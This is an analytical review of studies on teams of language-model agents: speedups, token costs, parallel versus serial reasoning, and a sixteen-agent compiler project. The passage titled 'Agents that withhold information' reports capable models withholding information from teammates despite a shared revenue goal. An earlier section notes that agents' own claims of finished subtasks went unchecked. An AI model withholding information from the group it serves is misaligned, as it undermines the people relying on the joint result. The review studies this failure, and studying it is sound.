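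### Twenty programming tasks

Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested Amdahl's law by timing teams of one to five agents. All the agents on a team ran the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. The teams wrote a library of mathematical functions, a program for analysing sales data and a program for drawing graphics. Each project had 20 subtasks, each of which was to write one function in its own file. The researchers supplied exact specifications and tests, so the agents did not have to design anything.

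Each project came in three versions. In the most divisible version, two of the 20 functions formed a chain and the other 18 were independent. The chain had ten functions in the mixed version and 16 in the most serial one. The researchers therefore set p, the parallelizable fraction, at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. They ran every combination of model, project, version and team size five times.

The agents worked in rounds. At the start of each round, every agent saw the status and owner of all 20 subtasks. The agents then replied simultaneously, and a program carried out their requests. In one experiment, the program assigned every subtask in advance, giving each chain to a single agent. In the other, the agents claimed subtasks themselves while exchanging messages.

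With preassigned tasks, the median team took about a quarter less time than one agent, a speedup of 1.36. When agents chose their own tasks, the median team took about 14 percent more time than one agent, a speedup of 0.88. Preassigned teams did best on the most divisible tasks, with a speedup of about 2.2. On the most serial tasks, their average speedup was only 1.13.

No agent acted as coordinator in the preassigned teams, which Mieczkowski and colleagues describe as centralized. A program divided the work almost instantly, using a list of dependencies that the researchers had written. A manager, human or artificial, would have to read the specifications and work out the dependencies before assigning anything. The 1.36 speedup therefore came from a good division of labor that the team spent no time or effort producing.

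The 0.88 probably makes self-assignment look better than it was, because the researchers left out the slowest runs. When a run reached a limit on the number of rounds, they excluded it and repeated it up to twice. This happened 91 times, always with self-assigning teams, and 60 of those times with GPT-5.2. The system also counted a subtask as finished when an agent said it was, without checking whether the function passed its tests, so some fast teams may have delivered faulty programs.

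These results support the popular idea that extra workers can slow a job down, but they do not test Brooks's law, because every agent was present from the start and none had to train a newcomer. A self-assigning team that takes longer than one agent more closely resembles a team past its peak size in Gunther's formula, and these teams had at most five members.

### Whether the Amdahl curve is a ceiling

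Mieczkowski and colleagues plot their results against a line labelled "Amdahl bound", which they treat as the fastest a team could finish. A team could finish these tasks faster than that, because one agent could write the chain of functions while the others wrote the independent ones. Assigning each chain to a single agent encouraged this overlap.

The true maximum speedup depends on the number of agents and the length of the critical path. The table compares it with the maximum given by Amdahl's formula, assuming that every function takes equally long.

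| Version | Longest chain | Two agents: Amdahl's formula | Two agents: ceiling | Five agents: Amdahl's formula | Five agents: ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most divisible | 2 of 20 | 1.82 | 2 | 3.57 | 5 |
| Mixed | 10 of 20 | 1.33 | 2 | 1.67 | 2 |
| Most serial | 16 of 20 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 1.19 | 1.25 |

The mistake matters most for the divisible tasks. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell well short of Amdahl's curve on these, and even further short of what was possible. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was not significantly below the curve, but a team of five on the curve would still take 40 percent longer than necessary. The experiment confirms that teams gain less when more of the work forms a chain, but it does not show that Amdahl's formula predicts how much they gain.

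The rules of the experiment also caused some of the waiting. The system did not let agents claim a subtask until they had marked everything it depended on as complete. But the specifications described each function so precisely that an agent could write one without seeing the function before it. In one run, an agent sent the same message for 13 rounds in a row, reporting that the code for tasks 6 to 16 was written and passing its tests but that the agent was still waiting for task 5. The message lists the sender as the owner of task 5, so if the transcript is accurate, the agent was waiting for itself.

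Other attempts to apply Amdahl's law to agents have less supporting evidence. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar formula for the speedup of agent teams but describes it as a heuristic that still needs validation.

### Where the time and tokens went

In teams that assigned their own tasks, agents interfered with each other's work. In one run with three Gemini agents, all three claimed the same subtask in the first round, a function for rounding numbers. One agent planned to keep two decimal places and another three. Agents also replaced files that other agents had finished and tried to write functions before the ones they depended on. The software had a lock to stop two agents from editing a file at once, but Mieczkowski and colleagues report that agents still overwrote each other's work.

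The median number of test failures was 19 for self-assigning teams and 4 for preassigned ones. The difference is good evidence of disorder, but the totals aren't counts of mistakes, because every test run covered all 20 functions and may have included some that nobody had written yet. If so, a team that took more rounds to finish, or tested more often, would record more failures even if its code was equally good.

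Self-assigning teams also sent more messages, and larger teams generally sent more than smaller ones. They had more idle rounds too, in which an agent used tokens and sent messages but completed no subtask. Some agents kept sending messages when they had nothing left to do. In one run on a mixed task, 45 percent of Gemini's replies achieved nothing. An idle agent repeatedly offered to help and sent congratulations such as "Great job Dev1 on completing task-10!"

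Preassigned teams lost more time waiting for slow agents than self-assigning teams did. A round ended only when every agent had replied, so the slowest reply delayed everyone. In the median round, the slowest agent took 2.64 seconds longer than the average on preassigned teams and 1.42 seconds longer on self-assigning teams. Mieczkowski and colleagues attribute the difference to the flexibility of self-assigning teams, where a fast agent can take over work that a slow one has not started.

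Unequal workloads probably explain part of this gap. An agent writing a function takes longer to reply than one reporting that it is idle, even if both run at the same speed. The gap was 3.91 seconds on the mixed tasks, where one agent had the whole chain, and 1.73 seconds on the most divisible tasks. Self-assigning teams were slower overall, so they lost more time through conflicts and idle rounds than they saved in this way.

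Teams also used more tokens. On the most serial tasks, preassigned teams used 5.83 times as many tokens as a single agent, for an average speedup of 1.13. Someone who needed the program urgently might accept that, but most users would do better with one agent. Preassigned teams did much better across all tasks. The typical team's token use rose by about the same factor as its speed, so a team that finished twice as fast used about twice as many tokens. For self-assigning teams, token use rose with team size but speedup did not.

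### Dividing a fixed budget

In the timing experiments, each extra agent brought extra computing power. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether a fixed amount of computing achieves more when several agents share it. They gave teams and single agents the same tools, instructions and overall computing budget, and compared how often they succeeded. A version of this study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

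Kim and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents worked separately, and a program joined their answers together without comparing them.
- Centralized teams had a coordinating agent that assigned work and checked the results.
- Decentralized teams discussed the problem until they agreed.
- Hybrid teams had a coordinator but also allowed some direct contact between workers.

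The researchers used six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and ran 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement. The table gives the average success rate of a single agent and the relative change for the best and worst kinds of team.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
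| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Centralized teams had the largest gain, raising success in financial analysis from 34.9 to 63.1 percent. This work divides naturally into separate subjects. One agent studied news and regulation, another read company filings, and a third examined operations. The coordinator then combined their findings. A single agent covered the same subjects one after another and in less depth.

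Crafting an object in Minecraft takes a short sequence of steps. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, so only the third agent did any necessary work. Teams of independent agents did worst, with a success rate of 17.0 percent, compared with 56.8 percent for a single agent.

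Extra agents might not do the same harm if they had budgets of their own. The average trial allowed only 4,800 tokens of reasoning, so a team that spent tokens on messages had fewer left for the task. A company that adds agents usually pays for more computing too. The fixed budget makes this a fair test of whether dividing the work is worthwhile, but not of how much sooner a larger team would finish. Kim and colleagues did not measure speedup, and their results do not test Amdahl's law or Brooks's law.

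A single agent needed an average of 7.2 turns, each made up of reasoning and a response, while centralized teams needed 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which the number of turns grows roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7. They concluded that under a fixed budget there is a "hard resource ceiling" beyond three or four agents, because each agent has too little of the budget left for its own reasoning.

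Their data don't support such a firm limit. With three agents, independent teams averaged 11.4 turns and decentralized teams 26.1, so how a team was organized made a large difference even at the same size. When the researchers tried teams of up to nine agents, those running Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. Centralized teams running the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less and less from adding agents beyond five.

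### What "error amplification" measures

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralized teams only 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text that agents produced during each run. The ratio of team to single-agent failure rates was only about 1.1 to 1.3. It could not have reached 17 for most of these tasks, because if a single agent fails at 50 tasks out of 100, a team can fail at most twice as often.

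The larger measure is also hard to interpret. Kim and colleagues define it by failures of coordination between agents, but they recorded none among independent agents, which never communicated. Error amplification did not significantly predict success after they accounted for other features of a team, such as its efficiency.

The researchers' counts of different types of error provide better evidence for the value of a coordinator. Single agents failed to use relevant information they already had in 15.8 to 25.2 percent of cases, compared with 24.1 percent for independent agents and 8.3 percent for centralized teams. This advantage may depend on how badly the independent teams combined their work, since software that compared their answers or took a vote might have caught some of the same errors without a coordinator.

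### When one agent is already good enough

Kim and colleagues concluded that adding agents tends not to help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. This is plausible, since a capable agent leaves fewer mistakes for others to correct. A high success rate also leaves less room for relative improvement, which explains part of the pattern. An agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time can improve its score by at most a quarter, while one at 35 percent could almost triple it.

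The threshold is a rough guide at best. In the office tasks, single agents succeeded 62.9 percent of the time, and decentralized teams still did slightly better. In the command-line tasks, single agents succeeded only 34.4 percent of the time, but centralized teams did much worse. Teams made a large gain on only one of the six benchmarks, financial analysis.

Kim and colleagues call this their most robust finding because the single agent's success rate remained significant under two stricter statistical tests. But that result shows only that teams tend to do well on the tasks that single agents do well. The tendency for extra agents to help less on those tasks was only suggestive under one test and not significant under the other.

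Measuring coordination also did little to improve predictions. A formula that used only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents accounted for 36 percent of the variation in results that the researchers had held back for testing. Adding all their measures of coordination and the interactions between them raised this to 37 percent. The full formula identified the best arrangement for 87 percent of the held-back combinations, so it may be more useful for choosing between types of team than for predicting success rates. It is uncertain whether the formula would work for other kinds of task, because the study used only six benchmarks, two of which had only 20 problems each.

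### Tokens per agent

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) tested teams of 1 to 32 agents. The teams built eight web applications, including an online shop and a library management system. Every agent ran a version of Kimi K2 and had a fixed role, such as product manager, architect or engineer. The researchers defined the optimal team size as the one that used the fewest tokens per agent. It was about eight for seven of the applications and six for the other.

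Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure, tokens per agent, does not directly capture quality or completion time. Suppose one agent uses 80,000 tokens to build an application. If seven more agents join and do nothing, tokens per agent fall to 10,000, but the application costs the same, takes just as long and is no better. A team could also lower its tokens per agent by leaving the application unfinished.

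Total token use kept rising as teams grew, but use per agent was lowest near eight agents. Total use therefore grew more slowly than the number of agents in smaller teams and faster in larger ones. The faster growth would be expected if agents in larger teams spent a growing share of their tokens on coordination, but the researchers could not separate those tokens from the ones spent on the work itself. Each extra engineer might also have written more code than the application needed.

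Wu and colleagues then proposed a design based on Brooks's surgical team. A coordinating agent divides the project, passes the parts to specialists and combines their work. Brooks's surgeon writes the program personally, but the coordinator delegates the writing, so the design is closer to an ordinary manager with a staff.

They compared it with MetaGPT, an existing system of agents in specialized roles, and with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each comparison covered five web applications, and the table gives the averages.

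| System | Required functions completed | Tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical team | 84% | 7,637 | 136.0 |
| MetaGPT | 51% | 1,896 | 23.5 |
| Surgical team (separate runs) | 85.7% | 7,437 | 214.5 |
| Claude Code | 82.0% | 7,280 | 159.7 |

The surgical team took almost six times as long as MetaGPT but completed far more of each application. Its completion rate was similar to Claude Code's, but it took about a third longer on average. Most of the extra time came from one application, which took the surgical team 463 seconds and Claude Code 225. On the other four, the surgical team was about 6 percent slower.

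Wu and colleagues argue that the design should suit large teams because the number of lines of communication grows in proportion to the number of specialists, not the number of pairs of specialists. The design does have this property, but they did not test the surgical team at different sizes. The slower results show that fewer lines of communication don't guarantee an earlier finish, since specialists may have to wait for the coordinator or for each other.

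### A claim of near-linear gains

*Reasoning-Aware Prompt Orchestration* (Dhrif, 2025) is much more optimistic, and claims that performance scales almost in proportion to the number of agents, up to 500. Dhrif's system passes each conversation between agents that specialize in grammar, knowledge or reasoning. Dhrif tested it on 1,000 conversations that a program generated from templates.

The claim concerns many separate conversations rather than one large project. A scheduler distributes the conversations among groups of agents, and no conversation needs the result of another. Adding agents can therefore increase the number of conversations completed in a given time, even if each one takes just as long, and near-linear gains would be unsurprising.

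Even the gain in throughput lacks clear evidence. Dhrif's table of results by number of agents reports memory, processor load and success rate, but not how many conversations the system completed per hour. The success rate fell from 95 percent with 10 agents to 86 percent with 500 and 84 percent with 1,000. The chance that the system picked the most suitable agent fell from 94 to 61 percent. Performance also fell sharply when a conversation passed between agents more than ten times, which suggests that long chains of dependent work remained difficult.

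Some of the figures are inconsistent. Dhrif states that coordination took less than 10 percent of computing time for up to 500 agents, but elsewhere that the system reduced coordination overhead from 68 to 31 percent. Dhrif also calculates that running eight processors for 72 hours uses about 23,040 processor-hours, but the correct figure is 576. These errors are a reason to wait for a replication before relying on the claim.

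### Agents that withhold information

*More Capable, Less Cooperative* reports an experiment in which some agents did not fully cooperate with their colleagues, even though they lost nothing by helping. This resembles the loafing seen in the rope experiments, although agents, unlike people, don't get tired or resent doing more than their share.

The experiment tested eight language models, each instructed to maximize the group's revenue. Groups running OpenAI's o3 achieved 17 percent of the best possible result, while groups running the weaker o3-mini achieved 50 percent. To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the communication and found that several capable models withheld information from others even though they gained nothing by it.

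Explicit rules for communication roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked the competence to work together, while small rewards for sharing helped models that withheld information. Developers therefore can't assume that a stronger model will cooperate better, or that identical copies with a common goal will share information.

Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together on programming tasks performed worse than one alone.

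### Small teams on short tasks

The subtasks in the timing experiments were so small that coordination could easily take longer than the work. An agent can write a rounding function in seconds, and reading a colleague's message about it may take nearly as long. If coordination adds 5 seconds to a 10-second subtask, it takes up a third of the agent's time, but 5 seconds added to an hour-long subtask hardly matter. Agents on a larger project would probably have more to discuss, but the time spent coordinating need not grow in proportion to the work. The speedup of 0.88 is therefore a poor forecast for teams whose members can work separately for hours.

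Other features of the experiment made teamwork unusually easy. Mieczkowski and colleagues had already divided each project into 20 parts and listed which parts depended on others. In most real projects, someone has to work out the parts and their dependencies, and agents may find halfway through that two parts do not fit together. Preassigned teams also needed hardly any of the flexible communication that *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) argues agents will need when working together in the open world, where fixed rules cannot cover the variety of situations they will meet.

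The results also depend on the model. Under identical conditions, teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to the speedup that Amdahl's law predicts on the most divisible tasks, while teams of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash did not. Developers have since replaced all three with newer models, and the models that Kim and colleagues tested are older still. Better models might make fewer conflicting edits and send fewer useless messages. They might also complete more tasks alone, leaving less for a team to add.

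Five agents are also too few to estimate what would happen with hundreds, which developers could divide into small groups that rarely need to communicate. None of these experimenters compared large teams organized this way while measuring how long a single project took, and none added agents to a project that was already late.

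## Many short attempts against one long line of reasoning

If each agent attempts the whole task alone and a person or program keeps the best result, the agents don't have to divide the work, exchange messages or wait for each other. But no single attempt gets faster, so extra agents save time only if many short or unreliable attempts can replace one long, careful attempt.

### When independent attempts work

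Suppose one attempt at a problem succeeds 1 percent of the time. The chance that a hundred independent attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or 37 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 percent. One worker who keeps trying needs 100 attempts on average, while a hundred workers trying at the same time need an average of 1.6 rounds, a speedup of about 63.

Making many short attempts works only if someone can recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Each attempt must also have a real chance of solving the problem. If a model always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the rest, its average success rate is 1 percent, but a hundred attempts at each problem will solve no more problems than one attempt at each.

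### Ten insights in a row

Suppose a problem needs ten successive insights, and each try at an insight takes one round and succeeds with probability 1/2. If workers can't tell whether an insight is right until they reach the end, a full attempt takes ten rounds and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success. With twenty insights, the chance is about one in a million.

If workers can check each insight immediately, they repeat only the step that failed. Each insight then takes one worker two tries on average, or 20 rounds for all ten. Several workers can also try the same step at once and share the first right answer. With N workers, at least one finds it in a given round with probability 1 − 1/2^N, so the average total is 10/(1 − 1/2^N) rounds. Nobody can look for the next insight before someone has found the last one, so the team needs at least 10 rounds however large N is, and the speedup never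 exceeds 2.

The table gives the average number of rounds until someone solves the problem.

| Workers | Blind full attempts | Workers check steps but don't share | Workers check and share steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,240 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 2,564 | 15.7 | 10.7 |
| 1,024 | 15.8 | 10.4 | 10 |

Blind attempts have by far the largest speedup, since 1,024 workers finish about 650 times as fast as one. But those 1,024 workers are only slightly faster than a single worker who checks each step, so a large speedup from extra workers can mean just that the method is wasteful.

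The limit of 2 follows from the probability of 1/2. If each insight took 100 tries on average, one worker would need 1,000 rounds and a very large team would still need about 10, so the speedup could approach 100. Extra workers therefore help more when each insight is harder to find.

### Choosing among the answers

A language model can give a different answer each time because software picks each token partly at random. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one right answer. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software faults, the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct repaired 15.9 percent with one attempt each and 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time repaired 43 percent with a single attempt.

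Those models are long out of date, but the pattern is still informative. Coverage often rose by a similar amount each time the number of attempts grew tenfold, so each further gain took ten times as many attempts as the last. The chance of success also varied between problems. If every attempt had a 15.9 percent chance of repairing any given fault, 250 attempts would have repaired practically all of them.

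Software tests identified the successful repairs automatically. Brown and colleagues had no such check for mathematical word problems, so they tried taking the most common answer or having another model score the answers. When they increased the number of attempts by Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 100 to 10,000, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9 to 98.44 percent. The share of problems for which they selected the right answer rose only from 40.50 to 41.41 percent. If the model usually makes the same mistake on a problem, voting selects that mistake even when a few attempts are right, and extra attempts make this more likely.

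Recent models still have trouble choosing the right answer from several attempts. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, tested five inexpensive models on 100 programming problems each. With one attempt per problem, the models solved 419 of the 500 cases. When each model wrote three programs per problem and chose one to submit, at least one program was right in 457 cases, but the models submitted a right one in only 376, fewer than with a single attempt.

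Most of this loss came from cases in which the model failed to name a usable choice. When the researchers kept the first completed program in those cases, the number of correct submissions rose to 437. Running each program on the examples in the problem statement, instead of asking the model to choose, gave 453 correct submissions, almost every case in which there was a correct program. The mathematics problems had no examples to test against. In 292 sets of three, having a model choose gave 186 right answers and a majority vote gave 182, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

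Independent attempts also require a way to discard failures, such as deleting a bad program, but an agent can't take back an email it has sent. For tasks in which agents operated apps, Yang and colleagues therefore had the models draft several plans and carry out only one. This lowered the average success rate by more than 4 percentage points. The result is weak evidence against comparing plans, because some of the models usually failed to complete the planning procedure.

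### The same budget spent both ways

A language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. A developer with a fixed number of tokens can use them for one long chain or several shorter ones.

In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared a sequential method with a parallel one on 456 hard programming-competition problems. They had trained their model to write and check programs. A single attempt at a problem took about 60,000 tokens and succeeded 34 percent of the time. In the sequential method, the model checked its program and revised it if it found a fault, for up to 16 rounds. In the parallel method, it wrote up to 16 programs separately, checked each one several times and submitted the one with the most favourable verdicts.

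With about 160,000 tokens per problem, the sequential method solved 49 percent of problems and the parallel method 45 percent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since each revision could correct a specific fault that separate programs could repeat. But the sequential method stopped improving at about 55 percent, after about 500,000 tokens. Running 16 sequential chains side by side raised the success rate to 61 percent but took 7.6 million tokens, about 15 times as many. With enough hardware, though, a user would wait only for the slowest chain.

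Even this model sometimes failed to select a correct program when it had generated one. In a separate test with an earlier version, at least one of eight programs was right for 54 percent of problems, but the program the model selected was right for only 48 percent.

*The Sequential Edge* (2025) also reports an advantage for longer reasoning. On a set of difficult science questions, one model scored 6.6 to 8.9 percentage points higher by repeatedly refining an answer than by voting among separate answers, with budgets from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens.

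*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared chains of reasoning of different lengths that models wrote for the same question. The shortest chains were right more often than the longest, by up to 34.5 percentage points. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that on several problems from a mathematics competition, the accuracy of the model DeepSeek-R1 rose with the length of its reasoning and then fell.

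These two results count against the assumption that more reasoning always helps, but they don't prove that length causes errors. A model that has made a mistake may write more because it is trying to correct it, and stopping it early would not supply the right answer. Yang and colleagues also cite two studies in which a single chain, beyond a certain length, did worse than several chains with the same total budget.

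Whether revision helps depends largely on whether the model can find its own mistakes. The model in the programming contest had special training in checking and gained 21 percentage points from revision. Yang and colleagues tested two models without adding such training, and a round of self-criticism barely changed the models' results in mathematics or programming. In the app tasks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed 78 of 160 without the added review and 55 with a review after every two steps. Extra steps are valuable when the worker can tell which ones to keep, as in the example of the ten insights.

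### Problems that resist parallel work

The example assumed that the ten insights had to come in order. Complexity theorists study whether some problems can only be solved by steps taken in order, whatever the method.

Complexity theorists count a problem as efficiently parallel if it can be solved in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of its size. The number of processors used may grow no faster than a fixed power of the size itself. Adding a list of numbers in pairs meets both conditions. The class P contains the problems that a single processor can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of their size. The hardest of these to parallelise are called P-complete. An efficient parallel method for any one of them would provide one for every problem in P.

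The standard P-complete problem is the circuit value problem. The input is a list of logic gates, each of which takes its inputs from earlier gates, and the task is to find the output of the last one. The obvious method is to work through the gates in order. Brent's technique for rewriting nested expressions doesn't help, because many gates may use the same earlier result, so writing the whole circuit as one expression can make it exponentially longer.

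Most complexity theorists believe that P-complete problems lack efficient parallel methods, but no one has proved it. Even if they are right, extra processors may help a great deal. A method that cut a million steps to a thousand would be very useful, but theorists would not count it as efficiently parallel if its running time grew in proportion to the problem's size.

In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) apply this theory to AI. They propose that progress on many important problems requires more successive steps, and that more parallel computing is not enough. They compare easy Sudoku puzzles, in which a solver can fill in many blanks independently, with hard ones, in which each blank depends on others. Many easy puzzles may take as much total work as one hard puzzle, but only the easy ones go faster with more solvers.

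Part of their case concerns the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A longer question gives each layer more to process at once but does not add layers, so the number of successive steps stays the same. Earlier researchers proved that one pass through a transformer with limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve without becoming unmanageably large.

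A chain of thought removes this limit. The model reads each token it has written before it produces the next, so a chain of 1,000 tokens gives it 1,000 successive passes. Theorists have proved that a transformer with a long enough chain can carry out any algorithm that runs in polynomial time. Many copies that each make a single pass don't gain this ability.

The evidence that real tasks need long chains is less secure. Theorists have proved that predicting certain cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple local rules, is P-complete. Liu and colleagues also prove that making good decisions in some specially constructed planning problems requires serial work, assuming that P-complete problems have no efficient parallel method. They only hypothesize that mathematical questions require it too, based on how school word problems resemble arithmetic circuits. A word problem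 could describe a circuit of any length, but the questions people ask may need only a few steps. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their arguments concern the worst case, and that parallel methods may solve most practical cases or give good enough approximations.

### Short chains in a maze

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, directly compare long and short chains of reasoning. The task is to decide which of two destinations in a network of points and links connects to the starting point. Exactly one does, so a random guess is right half the time.

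The first theorem shows that one chain can solve the task if its length may grow as a fixed power of the network's size. If each chain's length is fixed, a vote among many chains does little better than guessing on large networks, even if the number of chains grows as a power of the network's size. The proof assumes that some problems solvable with very little memory lie outside TC⁰, which is plausible but unproved. It covers voting only in the extreme case where chain length does not grow with the network.

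For longer chains, the researchers replaced the transformer with a simplified model in which a worker learns about the network only by asking for the neighbours of one point at a time. They proved that L − 1 questions are enough for a network of two separate paths of length L, but a worker who asks fewer than about half that many does no better than guessing.

Mirtaheri and colleagues proved a stronger result for workers who must explore outward from the start of a network with a series of junctions, each offering a short and a long route onward. If each attempt is somewhat too short, the number of attempts needed for a reliable vote grows exponentially with the number of junctions. This result is the basis for the claim in the paper's subtitle that one long chain can be worth exponentially many short ones. The theorem holds for these simplified workers, and the researchers acknowledge they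 have not proved that transformers have the same limits.

Their experiments with small transformers, trained on networks with up to five junctions, support the comparison. A model trained on examples of the shortest route did no better than random guessing at each junction, which finds the shortest route through the largest networks once in 768 attempts. A model trained on complete searches, including the wrong turns, solved the task every time. Three existing models with about 32 billion parameters also needed chains of roughly a thousand tokens before voting helped much. Once chains were long enough, adding more of them was a better use of tokens than lengthening them.

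Short attempts fail here because the workers don't share what they find. Workers who pooled their findings could solve the same task quickly, since joining neighbouring stretches of a path doubles their length in each round, and about ten rounds would cover a path of 1,024 links. Theorists therefore class finding a connection in a network as efficiently parallel, even though independent guesses do it very badly. The experiments are evidence against isolated short attempts, but not against teams that exchange results.

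### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Research mathematics is a much harder test. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, presents AI systems' results on 68 conjectures. All were unsolved in August 2026, and the mathematician Paul Erdős posed nearly all of them. The systems had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step, so recognising a correct proof was not an obstacle.

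In the official test, five models each had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, which solved five problems across all attempts.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
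| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

On equal terms, the official run produced three solutions for about $36,000, and all the attempts together produced five for over $220,000. By Epoch AI's figures, the official run cost roughly $20,000 for two solutions, so all the attempts together cost eleven times as much for two and a half times as many solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that their software charged Astra's tokens at the prices of an older model, about half the true ones, so attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually spent $545 to $572. At the true prices, the official run's 65 failures cost about $36,000. Astra also solved problem 1 during that run, for $405, but they did not count it because it exceeded the intended budget.

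This comparison can't separate the value of more attempts from that of longer ones, because the later attempts had larger budgets, the agent's setup varied, and some problems got more tries than others. All three additional solutions cost more than $300, which suggests that longer attempts mattered. But Astra solved problems 548 and 571 only once in three tries, so repetition may have mattered too. Each attempt also wasn't necessarily a single line of reasoning, because the agent could delegate work to other agents.

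The results show that success depended heavily on the problem. Astra succeeded in 14 of about 200 completed attempts. If every problem had been equally difficult, those successes would have covered about 13 problems, but ten of the 14 were on two problems. Astra made two to five attempts on each of 56 other problems, 172 in total, and solved none of them.

Repetition could still have saved time on the easier problems. The six solutions to problem 74 took 5, 6, 8, 12, 15 and 19 hours, an average of almost 11. Someone who started all six attempts together would have had an answer after 5 hours, just over twice as fast as the average attempt, but with six times as many agents. Adamczewski and Bloom think the six solutions contain three distinct arguments, so the extra attempts also seem to have produced some variety.

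Some of the problems that Astra repeatedly failed to solve were still within reach. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI. It is unclear from the count alone whether a better model, longer attempts or more attempts made the difference. To compare longer attempts with more attempts, a researcher could give the same agent $1,200 per problem, either as one attempt or as four $300 attempts, and count how many problems it solved each way.

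## Reports from large deployments of AI agents

Software companies have given agents far larger projects than the 20 short functions in the timing experiments. Developers have published detailed accounts of three projects in which at least 16 agents worked on one program for a week or more.

### A compiler by sixteen agents

In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Carlini described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a processor can execute, and this one was meant to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Carlini gave the agents no coordinator and no messaging system. Each agent chose its own next task, usually the most obvious one, and claimed it by adding a small file to a shared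 folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system forced the later one to choose again.

After each task, an agent started a new session with no memory of the last. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions, and agents spent a significant part of that time finding their way around the code. Brooks's newcomers also had to learn the project, but experienced workers had to stop work to teach them. These agents learned from notes left by earlier sessions, which Carlini had told every agent to keep up to date, so teaching took very little of the team's time.

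The early work was easy to divide because the compiler had to pass hundreds of independent tests, so each agent took a different failing one. Once 99 percent of the tests passed, each agent tried to compile a different small open-source program. The agents got stuck when they moved on to the kernel. They all ran into the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes, so 16 agents were no better than one.

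Carlini solved this problem with GCC, an established C compiler. He wrote a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the new compiler had mishandled something in its share of the files. An agent could then find the bug by switching more of those files to GCC. Agents with different selections found different bugs and could fix them at the same time.

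Suppose the new compiler has 48 bugs that take an hour each to fix, and each bug stops the kernel before the next one appears. The agents must then fix the bugs one at a time, so 16 agents need 48 hours, as long as one agent would. If the agents can find all the bugs at once, they need only 3 hours. The repair work is the same either way, but the search method determines whether it is serial. Finding the bugs all at once required a finished compiler that already did the job, which people inventing a new kind of program don't have.

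The agents' compiler can build Linux for three types of processor, although for one of them it relies on GCC for a small part of the job. The programs it produces are less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026) reports that the compiler engineer Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

Carlini tried hard to remove the remaining faults, but fixes and new features frequently broke things that had worked. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. The previous model, Opus 4.5, could write a compiler that passed large test suites, but the compiler could not build any large real program. By the end of the project, using a better model would probably have helped more than adding a seventeenth agent.

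### From twenty equals to hundreds of workers

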